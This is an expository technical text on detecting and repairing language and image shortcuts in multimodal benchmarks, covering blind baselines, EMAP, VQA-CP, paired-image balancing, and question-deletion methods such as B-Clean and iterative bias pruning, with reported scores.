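Suppose every picture in a dataset shows a lamp that is either on or off, and every question is either "Is the lamp on?" or "Is the lamp off?" The four combinations of picture and question are equally common.

| | Picture: lamp on | Picture: lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the lamp on?" | yes | no |
| "Is the lamp off?" | no | yes |

A language-only model isn't given the state of the lamp, and a vision-only model isn't given the question that goes with the picture, so each is right half the time. A model given both inputs can score 100%.

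The answer is "no" when either the question asks about "on" or the lamp is on, but not both. This rule is called exclusive or, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) describes it as the canonical example of synergy, which is information that exists only in a combination of inputs. The two inputs together supply one bit of information about the answer, and each alone supplies none.

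The lamp dataset is a tiny but fair test of vision. Now suppose two people write yes/no questions about photographs from two websites. To keep the answers balanced, the designer asks the first writer for questions about the first site's photographs with the answer "yes" and questions about the second site's with the answer "no". The second writer does the reverse. The numbers of "yes" and "no" questions are then equal for each writer and for each website.

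However, the first writer always leaves out the question mark, and the first website puts a thin border around its photographs. "Yes" is therefore right when an item has both a missing question mark and a border, or neither. If the items contain no other clues, both baselines score 50%, and a model trained on this data can score 100% without recognising any objects. Chance, both baseline scores, the full-input score and the human score could all match those for the lamp dataset.

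A zero-shot model would not have learned this rule, so the rule is mainly a risk to the scores of models trained on the dataset or on data made the same way.

A single input can also hold information about the answer that accuracy doesn't reveal. Suppose the text says whether the kitchen lamp is on, the picture shows whether the hall lamp is on, and the question is whether both are on. If the four combinations are equally common, a language-only model that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. It can't do better, because when the text says the kitchen lamp is on, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. But when the text says the kitchen lamp is off, the answer must be "no".

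Liang, Cheng and colleagues measured this in bits in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023). For a rule of this kind, 0.31 bits are available from either input alone, and a further 0.5 bits only from the two together. For exclusive or, neither input alone gives any information, and the two together give 1 bit. A designer can detect the difference by checking both a baseline's accuracy and the probabilities it gives to each answer.

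### Labels hidden in SNLI

Feng and colleagues made the same point with two altered versions of SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For the first, they copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then appears with three conflicting labels, so a hypothesis-only model can't beat 33.3% accuracy, but a full-input model can get the answer from the premise alone. A premise-only baseline would reveal this flaw, which is a good reason to withhold each input in turn.

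In their second version, a meaningless code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label, so both baselines fail.

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word leaves all three labels equally likely. If the dataset contained only the nine pairs of code words, neither baseline could beat 33.3%, but a full-input model could score 100%. With the original sentences included, a hypothesis-only model could presumably still use the habits of SNLI's writers, but its score would not reveal the code words.

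Feng and colleagues also looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 88.28% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%.

Researchers call the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong "hard" because they assume these examples require reading both sentences. The extra noun recovered 4.5 of the 29.9 percentage points of accuracy that the hypothesis-only model had lost, or 15% of the hard examples.

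In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The right label is "contradiction", because the boy in the premise is smiling at the camera. The most similar training examples also had people smiling at cameras in the premise and someone crying in the hypothesis. The classifier had apparently learned that "camera" and "crying" together mean "contradiction".

Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person. It is less clear that the noun is useless in another of their examples, which pairs "train" with the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys". Someone who knew that the premise mentioned a train could reasonably lean towards "entailment". Some of the 4.5 points may therefore come from weak but fair evidence, though a hypothesis-only test would have missed all of them.

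A designer could adapt the experiment to images by giving a text-only model the question and the name of one object in the picture. That is too little information to answer most questions without shortcuts, so if accuracy rises a lot, the dataset probably contains simple patterns that link the two inputs.

### Weak probes

A low score also depends on the probe, the model that a designer uses to look for patterns. The simple classifier that Gururangan and colleagues used on SNLI scored 67.0% with the hypotheses alone, three points less than the BERT classifier on the same dataset. A designer who had used only the simple classifier would have counted those three points as examples that need both sentences.

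*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures how much information about the answers a given family of models can extract from the input. A larger family that includes the first can extract at least as much. A high single-modality score from a small model is therefore still evidence of skew after stronger models arrive, but a low score may reflect only the small model's limits.

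SWAG is a text-only multiple-choice dataset whose designers chose wrong answers that fooled a group of classifiers, many of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering may produce questions just hard enough to fool the classifiers used to filter them.

A single-modality score depends on the amount of training as well as the size of the model. Before training on the questions, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, and the scores diverged only after that training. Brown and colleagues regard even a trained model's small gain as a lower bound on what a model could learn from the text. They add that no baseline without the image can find a pattern that involves the image.

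Chance variation also limits what a null result shows. A model that scores exactly 25% on 1,000 four-option questions might still be answering about 36 of them without guessing. On 100 questions, it might be answering about 11 without guessing.

Designers should therefore report which models they used as probes, how much they trained them and how uncertain the scores are.

### Rules that combine words and objects

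Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the second version of VQA for shortcuts that use both inputs. They reduced each of about 413,000 training examples to a checklist of the words in the question, the objects that a detection program found in the image, and the answer. The checklist covered about 13,000 words, 1,600 types of object and 3,000 answers. They then looked for simple rules:

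1. A search program listed the combinations of words, objects and an answer that occurred together in at least about eight examples.
2. The researchers turned each combination into a rule. For example, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis".
3. They removed rules that were right for fewer than 30% of the examples they matched.
4. If several rules had the same words and objects, they kept the one that was right most often. They also removed a longer rule if a shorter one with the same answer was right more often.

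This left about 1.12 million rules. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, about 90%, use both. The tennis rule was right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matched and 98.97% of 291 validation examples. It ignores word order and object positions, so it fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the picture shows a racket and a soccer field.

The 90% figure overstates how much shortcuts depend on both inputs. Many rules overlap, and words can be combined with objects in far more ways than words alone can be combined. For example, one rule answers questions that contain "animals" and "what" about a picture with a giraffe, and another does the same for questions that also contain "these". A rule can rest on as few as eight examples, so a longer rule can also beat a shorter one by luck.

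The researchers next sorted the 214,354 validation questions. They put 63,298 in the counterexamples because every matching rule gave a wrong answer, and 147,681 in an easy set because at least one gave the right answer. No rule matched the other 3,375. They call the evaluation VQA-CounterExamples, or VQA-CE, and it does not require retraining the models under test.

The table shows several models' scores on these sets. UpDown, BLOCK and ViLBERT are full-input models of the time. The last five rows are versions of UpDown with methods meant to stop it from relying on the question alone. The final column gives scores on VQA-CP, an older benchmark that redistributes VQA's questions so that the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and test.

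| Model | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy set | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, combined by vote | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 | 22.64 |
| Image-only network | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 | 19.31 |
| Question-only network | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 | 15.95 |
| UpDown | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 | 38.69 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 | not tested |
| UpDown with RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
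| UpDown with LMH | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
| UpDown with LMH and CSS | 53.55 | 34.36 | 62.08 | 58.95 |
| UpDown with LfF | 63.57 | 34.27 | 76.60 | 39.49 |
| UpDown with RandImg | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |

The full-input models scored about 29 to 31 percentage points lower on the counterexamples than on all questions, and Dancette and colleagues infer that they rely on the shortcuts. But part of the drop probably has another cause, since "yes" and "no" are much rarer among the counterexamples, and questions with unusual answers may be harder even for a model that uses no shortcuts. A human score on the same questions would help separate the two causes.

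The evaluation is more useful for comparing models. BLOCK scored 0.37 points higher than UpDown overall, but its advantage came entirely from the easy set, and it scored a point lower on the counterexamples.

The debiasing methods did badly. LMH with CSS raised UpDown's score by 19 points on VQA-CP but by only 0.45 on the counterexamples, and lowered it by almost ten points on all questions. The best gain on the counterexamples was 0.50 points, which retraining with a different random seed might erase. Dancette and colleagues suspect that several methods succeeded on VQA-CP by exploiting known differences between its training and test answers. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey, also warns that methods built for language bias may not reduce VQA's natural shortcuts.

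Some rules show what a question-only baseline misses. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation questions and was wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time, including the four times it was wrong. The question-only network never did, and mostly answered "baseball". The researchers picked the rules that agreed best with the models from more than a million, so a few such matches could be luck, but the pattern is plausible.

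One can debate whether the tennis rule is a shortcut, since noticing a racket is a kind of seeing. It is a shortcut in that the model never has to work out what the question refers to. A benchmark that claims to test object detection could accept the rule, but one that claims to test reasoning about a scene could not.

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) extends the approach to nine test sets, each built around a different shortcut. The shortcuts partly depend on one another, so a low score on one set may be due to another set's shortcut.

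### The closest sum of a text part and an image part

The rules of Dancette and colleagues can find only patterns that their checklist can express. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) instead start from a trained model and measure how much of its accuracy remains when it can't combine its inputs.

For each possible answer, the model gives a text t and an image v a numerical score, f(t, v). The model is additive if its scores can be written as

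f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

In an additive model, the text adds the same amount to an answer's score whatever the image shows. The method of Hessel and Lee replaces a model's scores with the closest additive ones. They call it empirical multimodally-additive projection, or EMAP. For a set of N items, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on every text paired with every image, including the pairs that don't belong together. This gives N² sets of scores.
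2. For each text, average the scores over all N images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all N texts.
4. Average all N² sets of scores.
5. For each real item, add its text average to its image average and subtract the overall average.
6. Take the answer with the highest new score, and compare the accuracy with that of the original model.

Step 5 subtracts the overall average because the text average and the image average each include it. One equation in the paper has a plus sign there, but the algorithm and the worked example subtract. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come closer to the original scores in squared error over all N² pairs.

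The worked example has three items and a yes/no task, where a positive score means "yes". The real items are on the diagonal, so text 1 belongs with image 1, and so on.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Image average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 (overall) |

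For the first item, the new score is −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60, or −0.8. The other two scores are 2.1 and 0.5. All three keep their original sign, so the model gives the same answers without combining its inputs. If 0.60 were added by mistake instead of subtracted, the first score would be 0.4, and the answer would change from "no" to "yes".

The lamp dataset gives the opposite result. Suppose a perfect model scores +1 when the answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". Each question has one picture with each answer, so its scores average zero. Each picture's scores also average zero, as do the scores overall. Every new score is therefore zero, and accuracy falls to chance.

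Hessel and Lee first checked that EMAP lowers scores where it should. They made an artificial dataset in which the answer depends on whether two random vectors, one for each input, point in broadly the same direction. A neural network scored 99.0% on it, and 53.8% after EMAP. They then fine-tuned LXMERT, a full-input model, on the second version of VQA and on GQA, two datasets whose designers had tried to balance the answers. EMAP lowered LXMERT's score from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Both scores after EMAP were still well above those from always giving the most common answer, which were 23.4% on VQA and 18.1% on GQA.

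They also tested seven tasks built from social media posts. The designers of these tasks had not balanced them in this way. The table shows four of the seven. "Linear model" means a simple additive model trained on both inputs.

| Task | Better single input | Linear model | Best full-input model | Same model after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an Instagram post | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
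| Popularity of a Reddit post | 61.1 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of a tweet (larger dataset) | 73.1 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| How a tweet's text and image relate | 47.2 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |

The tasks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row. EMAP made a noticeable difference only on the last task, where it lowered the score by 2.4 points. On the three tasks not shown, scores changed by at most 0.4 points.

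On the tweet sentiment task, the best full-input model scored almost eight points higher than the better single-input model and almost five points higher than the linear model. It lost only 0.2 points after EMAP, so nearly all of its advantage came from processing each input well and adding up the evidence, even though many researchers would take such a lead over single-modality baselines as evidence that the model combined the text with the image.

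### What EMAP can and can't detect

An additive model can answer many questions that need both inputs. If each input carries one bit, there are 16 possible rules for a yes/no answer, and an additive model can follow all of them except exclusive or and its opposite. For the question about the kitchen and hall lamps, a model can add one point for each lamp that is on and answer "yes" if the total is two. EMAP would show no loss on this item, even though the item needs both inputs. An additive model could also follow the tennis rule, because "what sport" can raise the scores of all sports while a racket raises the score of "tennis". A small loss therefore doesn't mean that one input is enough, or that the model avoids shortcuts that use both.

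Additive models soon fail as the inputs get more bits. Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random rules with three bits in each input, and an additive model could not fit any of them perfectly.

A large loss under EMAP shows that the model combined its inputs, but not that it combined them as the designer intended. A model that had learned the missing question marks and the photograph borders, or the code words of Feng and colleagues, would fall to chance just as a model that had learned to look at lamps would.

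EMAP also gives only the additive scores closest to those of one particular model, so another additive model may be more accurate. Text-only models scored 44.3% on VQA's full test set, compared with 40.5% for LXMERT after EMAP, though on different questions. Hessel and Lee therefore recommend reporting EMAP alongside the strongest single-modality and additive models a designer can train.

The number of model runs EMAP needs seriously limits its use. An ordinary evaluation of MMMU-Pro takes 1,730 runs, while EMAP would take about three million. For the whole VQA validation set, EMAP would take about 46 billion. Hessel and Lee instead average results over random samples of 500 items, with 250,000 runs per sample. They used 15 samples for VQA and GQA.

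*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies InterSHAP, a measure that needs less computation, to a model that predicts cancer survival. InterSHAP runs the model four times per item, with both inputs, each input alone and neither, and compares the outputs. It replaces a missing input with the dataset's average. Its interaction term is zero if the model is additive.

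Many current benchmarks are also a poor fit for EMAP because their answer options change from question to question. Option B might be "tennis" in one item and "three" in the next, so averaging an image's score for B over all the questions is meaningless. EMAP works best when every item has the same possible answers, as with yes/no questions. It also needs the model's numerical scores, which companies don't always provide.

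### Measuring a model or measuring a dataset

Hessel and Lee say that EMAP measures a particular model on a particular dataset and can't establish what kind of reasoning a real task requires. They give three possible explanations for the small losses on the social media tasks: the tasks may not require combining the inputs, the models may have had too few examples to learn how, or the models may have processed each input too poorly to combine them usefully. The last two are faults of the models, so a stronger model could show a larger loss. A large loss is firmer evidence about the dataset, since it shows that at least one model gained accuracy by combining the inputs.

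Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) give the same caution about a newer method in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. They estimated the synergy in the answers of 26 open models on four benchmarks. Average synergy was high on MMBench and POPE, and much lower on PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, and Reefknot, which tests for hallucinations. They describe these results as profiles of how models behave, "not labels of the datasets themselves". Model families also differed consistently, with some relying more on combining the inputs and others more on language. The method ignores the answer key, so a model can show high synergy while being wrong.

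The MMBench result seems to conflict with that of Madaan and colleagues, whose models scored 41 points above chance on the benchmark when given the right image and a wrong question. The answer options probably explain the difference. Xiu and colleagues replaced all the text with noise, presumably including the options. If a model can find the answer by matching the options to the picture, their method counts this as synergy, even though the model didn't need the question.

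An ordinary vision-only baseline also misses such matches if the designer withholds the options along with the question.

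## Repairing a dataset that fails the check

A designer who finds skew can add items that cancel the pattern, move questions between the training and test data, rewrite the answer options, or delete the questions that a model can guess. Adding items takes the most work, because people have to find or make new images and answer questions about them. Deleting questions takes little work and lowers the blind score, but it also changes the benchmark in ways that score doesn't measure.

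### Asking each question about two images

If the same question comes with two images that need different answers, a model can't tell from the question alone which answer is right. Zhang and colleagues built such pairs for their yes/no questions about clipart scenes. They gave workers a scene and its question, and told them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Workers gave up on 2,137 of the 17,760 scenes, because the clipart library lacked what they needed, such as rain.

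Goyal and colleagues couldn't rearrange photographs like this, so for the second version of VQA they looked for a second photograph instead:

1. An image-recognition network converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and the researchers found the 24 photographs with the closest numbers.
2. A worker saw those 24 photographs, the question and its original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question made sense but the answer was different.
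3. Ten other workers answered the question about the new photograph, and their most common answer became the reference.

"What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the new photograph shows a woman. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the object asked about was small and the similar photographs didn't contain it. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer was the same for the new photograph as for the original. The repair produced about 479,000 new items, which needed about 4.8 million new answers.

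The table shows what this bought. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question-only network | 48.21 | 41.40 | 43.01 |
| Same design with the image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 51.62 |
| Strongest full-input model | 60.36 | 54.22 | 59.14 |

The question-only network lost 6.8 points when first tested on the balanced data. The full-input models lost about as much, so they had been relying on the same patterns. After training on the balanced data, the strongest model recovered most of its loss but the question-only network recovered little, and the gap between them grew from 12.2 points to 16.1.

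### Why a question-only model can still score 50%

If every question in a yes/no dataset appears twice, once with a picture for which the answer is "yes" and once with a picture for which it is "no", a model given only the question will score exactly 50%. It gives the same answer both times, so it is right once per pair. If open-ended questions are paired so that the two pictures have different answers, the model is right at most once per pair and can score no more than 50%.

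A model given only the questions can therefore score 50% when items are scored individually, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are right.

A blind model is certain to score zero on these pairs only if it gives the same reply each time. Many current models sample their replies, so a blind model might say "yes" with probability p on each try. It then gets both halves of a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p is one half. A designer should either turn off sampling for this test or treat 25% as the chance level.

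The clipart results show the value of scoring by pairs. On the balanced test set, a question-only network trained on balanced data scored 63.33% item by item, and always answering "no" scored 63.85%. Both scores are above 50% because VQA's scoring rule can give credit to both "yes" and "no" on the same question. The question-only network scored 0% by pairs. The best model that used the image scored 34.73% by pairs when trained on balanced data and 9.84% when trained on unbalanced data.

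VQA's pairs are also incomplete, which raises the score a question-only model can reach. Of every 100 original questions, 22 have one photograph and 78 have two, which makes 178 items. If 7 of the 78 pairs share an answer, a perfect question-only guesser could get the 22 single items, the 14 items in those 7 pairs and one item from each of the other 71 pairs. That is 107 of 178, or about 60%. On the yes/no questions in the test set, the real question-only network scored 67.01% and always answering "yes" scored 61.20%, so the wording still gave some information about the answer.

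Full-input models did badly on pairs at the time. One model that Goyal and colleagues tested got both halves right for 13.5% of pairs when trained on the original data and 17.7% when trained on the balanced data. It gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs with the original training data and 49.4% with the balanced data.

### Changing the text as well as the image

Pairs of photographs remove clues from the question but not from the image. Kiela and colleagues tried to deal with clues in both the text and the image when they built the Hateful Memes dataset. For memes that annotators had rated as hateful, they collected "benign confounders", which are the smallest replacements of the picture or the text that make a hateful meme harmless. The original meme and its confounder share either the text or the picture but have different labels.

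The process also identified memes whose image or text was hateful on its own. If no replacement text could make a meme harmless, its image was hateful, and if no replacement image could, its text was hateful. Kiela and colleagues found that almost all such memes were hateful because of their text.

*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) gives the mix in the evaluation sets:

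- 40% of the memes are hateful only in combination
- 10% are hateful in one input
- 20% are harmless and share their text with a hateful meme
- 20% are harmless and share their picture with a hateful meme
- 10% are unrelated harmless memes

If each harmless copy has its own hateful partner, a text-only model must get one meme wrong in every pair that shares the same text. Those errors make up 20% of the dataset, so the model could in principle score 80%. The same limit applies to an image-only model. The confounders therefore limit how well a single-modality model can score, but the limit is well above the 50% chance level.

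*NaturalBench* (2024) applies the pairing in both directions. Each item is a group of two questions and two photographs, in which each question has different answers for the two photographs and each photograph has different answers for the two questions. A model that ignores either the photograph or the question gets half of the answers right. The benchmark reports three stricter scores. Question accuracy requires correct answers to a question for both photographs, image accuracy requires correct answers to both questions about a photograph, and group accuracy requires all four answers to be correct. Guessing each answer by coin flip would score 25%, 25% and 6.25%, respectively.

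GPT-3.5 scored no better than chance on the benchmark without the photographs. The open models of 2024, which were given the photographs, scored 55 to 70 points below people. Question accuracy was always lower than image accuracy, meaning that models had more trouble changing their answer when the photograph changed than when the question did. One would expect this if they relied on the question.

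### Making training and test answers differ

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) found a way to repair VQA without new images or answers. They made VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors) by pooling VQA's training and validation questions and splitting them again so that the usual answers differ between the two parts.

To re-split VQA, the researchers first grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go in one group if both answers are "white", but the question about the dog goes in another group if the answer is "black". A program then assigned whole groups to the training or the test part, and tried to make sure that words in the test questions also appeared in training. For the second version of VQA, 99.01% of the content words in the test questions did. If the "white"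 group is in the training part, few test questions will have that answer, so a model that has learned to guess "white" will usually be wrong.

| Model | VQA, second version | VQA-CP, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02 | 24.96 |
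| Strongest full-input model | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The last three are full-input models. Every score fell by more than 20 points, and two of the models swapped places.

The new split lowers the scores of models that learned the old answers, but the questions are still as guessable as before, and may be more guessable within the test part. If all the "yes" answers to "Is the" questions go to training and all the "no" answers go to the test, then "no" is right for every such question in the test. A text-only model trained on part of the test set would quickly learn this. A zero-shot model isn't trained on the training part, so the new split doesn't affect it.

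In VQA-CP, answers that are common in the training set are rare in the test set, and vice versa. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easily a method could exploit this. They wrote a program that ignores the image, counts the training answers for each of 65 question types, and then picks answers at random, favoring those that were rarer in training.

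| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown, a full-input model | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Upside-down random guessing | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| UpDown, top answer struck out | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| UpDown with random-image penalty | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

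The random guesser beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. Removing UpDown's top answer nearly doubled its yes/no score. The last row shows RandImg, the method that helped UpDown so little on VQA-CounterExamples. RandImg trains the model to have low confidence when a question is paired with the wrong image. It raised the test score by 16.6 points but lowered the score on ordinary questions by 10.5 points.

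Most researchers had missed this drawback for two reasons. VQA-CP has no validation set, so they tuned their methods on the test set. They also measured ordinary performance by retraining on the second version of VQA, where the answers are more even and the trick does little harm. Teney and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training questions and scoring the same trained model on those and on the test set. They also advise reporting the "other" questions separately, because guesses on those are almost never right.

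### Rewriting the answer options

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the clues are often in the options, and changing the options takes less work than finding new images. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues removed the questions that text-only models could answer, then raised the number of options from four to ten. These two steps significantly lowered the accuracy of text-only models. Reviewers then removed 70 more questions, which left 1,730.

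Some of that fall comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly. Suppose a model can answer 30% of the questions without the image and guesses at random on the rest. With four options it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%, and with ten options it scores 37%. Correcting for chance gives 30% in both cases. A designer should therefore correct blind scores for chance before comparing them across a change in the number of options.

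Adding more options helps little if the new ones are recognisably fake. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, found an example at the self-driving car company Zoox. Their questions ask what a chosen vehicle or other road user does in a ten-second clip seen from above. Gemini 2.5 wrote a description of each recorded manoeuvre as the right answer, along with three wrong answers. The researchers spread the right answers evenly over the letters and found no giveaways in a sample of the questions. Even so, the best of three pretrained models scored 38.1% without the video, against 25% for chance.

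They then fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on questions like these and tested it with the video blanked out. On the questions without "agent not visible" as an option, it scored 91.9%, or 66.9 points above chance. With the video, the same model scored 93.8% on the full test set.

The repair replaced the model-written wrong answers with right answers from other clips, changing the name of the vehicle to match. A model trained on the new data scored 27.9% with the video blanked out, only 2.9 points above chance.

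This works because every sentence in the option lists is the right answer to some question, so its style gives no clue to whether it is right. It also depends on the manoeuvres being equally common, as they were here. If going straight were three times as common as each of the others, a guesser who always picked "straight" would score 50% on questions that offered it alongside three other manoeuvres, because it would be right three times out of six.

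With the same training, the model's accuracy with the video fell from 93.8% to 75.7% on the repaired questions. It rose to 92.1% when the researchers also trained the part of the model that processes images and left out the answer options early in training. The repaired questions can therefore still be answered from the video.

The 2.9-point figure comes from only one small model and one task. Kulgod and colleagues also trained the model with the video and blanked the video only for the test, so a model trained on the text alone might learn clues that theirs did not need. Borrowing options from other questions suits datasets whose questions are all much alike. In a benchmark like MMMU, an option from one question would rarely be a plausible wrong answer to another.

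### Deleting the questions that blind models solve

Deleting guessable questions is the most common repair for recent benchmarks. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a benchmark made by excluding questions that text-only models answered correctly and then choosing the final set by hand. The paper reports that 22 text-only models (GPT-4, Gemini Pro and 20 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters) scored close to random guessing on MMStar. Each prompt included two worked examples, because scores without them were too poor to compare.

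To filter MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues required their text-only models to answer even when the models replied that they needed the image. This requirement resembles the guess prompt used to filter MicroVQA, so MMMU-Pro's filter may also have missed questions that a model can answer without the image under an ordinary prompt.

The rule for deleting a question matters as much as the choice of models. Yuan and colleagues averaged 40 replies per question, so chance had almost no effect on which questions they deleted. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which audits questions about traffic videos, measures whether text-only models answer each question correctly and confidently, and how much the video raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A question is a strong candidate for removal if text-only models are confidently right and the video adds nothing. This rule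 keeps questions that a model can partly guess but answers much better with the video.

### B-Clean and lucky guesses

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter rule called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison answers the whole benchmark without the images, under the ordinary prompt. The designer deletes each question that at least one model got right, then scores all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images. The team applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

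| Benchmark | Questions | Right without images (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro) | Deleted | Deleted if all three guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 1,730 | 829, 858, 772 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, five options | 2,000 | 877, 984, 758 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA, five options | 1,042 | 456, 468, 335 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

The last column is calculated as follows. A random guesser misses a four-option question with probability 3/4. Three independent guessers all miss it with probability (3/4)³, or 42.2%, so at least one gets it right 57.8% of the time. B-Clean would therefore delete about 58% of a four-option benchmark even if its questions were flawless. Luck alone would account for about 1,000 deletions from MMMU-Pro, and the actual number was 1,302.

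The comparison depends heavily on the number of options per question. Asadi and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as having four, while Yue and colleagues describe raising the number to ten. With ten options, three guessers would delete only 27% of the questions, so guessing would not explain most of the real deletions.

The overlap between models' correct answers is also informative, because several models should get a question right if it gives its answer away. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions survived, against about 251 if the three models' successes had been unrelated, so the models tended to solve the same questions. On MicroVQA, 240 survived against an expected 219. The models barely agreed on which of its questions they could answer, so one model's success is weak evidence that a question gives its answer away.

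B-Clean also biases the remaining questions against the models used to filter them, because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that gave the same answers with the image would score zero on these questions, whereas on ordinary questions some of those answers would be right. This may help explain why GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% chance level. The two Gemini models fell to 22.1% and 23.2%. The remaining questions may also be very hard, or some may have wrong answer keys.

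Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions out of 428. The same two models also swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM, where the difference was about ten questions out of 514. Neither new order is reliable, but the fact that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is harder to attribute to chance.

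They warn that the cleaned scores are relative and should not be compared with the scores of models that took no part in the cleaning. Each model added to the cleaning also shrinks the set, because any question it gets right is deleted. Ten models guessing at random would leave only 5.6% of a four-option benchmark, so the method doesn't suit a public leaderboard. Collecting several replies from each model, and deleting only the questions it gets right much more often than chance, would prevent most deletions caused by lucky guesses.

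### Iterative pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

Deleting every guessable question at once can create a new pattern. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, 60 with the answer "2" and 40 with the answer "3". A text-only model learns to answer "2", so all 60 look guessable. If the designer deletes them, the answer to every remaining question is "3".

Adversarial filtering avoids this by working in small steps against a model that keeps adapting. Brown and colleagues base their version, Iterative Bias Pruning, on an earlier algorithm called AFLite. It uses the bias score s(x) from the Test-set Stress-Test, or the gain in that score from training:

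1. Compute the score of every remaining question.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen limit, or if the number of deleted questions has reached a chosen maximum.
3. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores, and return to step 1.

In the counting example, removing questions in batches of ten would reduce the "2"s to 40, at which point neither answer is a better guess than the other. Each round requires rerunning the test, which for VSI-Bench takes about 36 minutes with a language model on one Nvidia H200 chip and seconds with a random forest.

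Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the best-known product of this work, with filters they wrote by hand for each type of question, not with the algorithm. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind, and they deleted 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, or 54.0%. On the remaining questions, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the vision-blind gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7.

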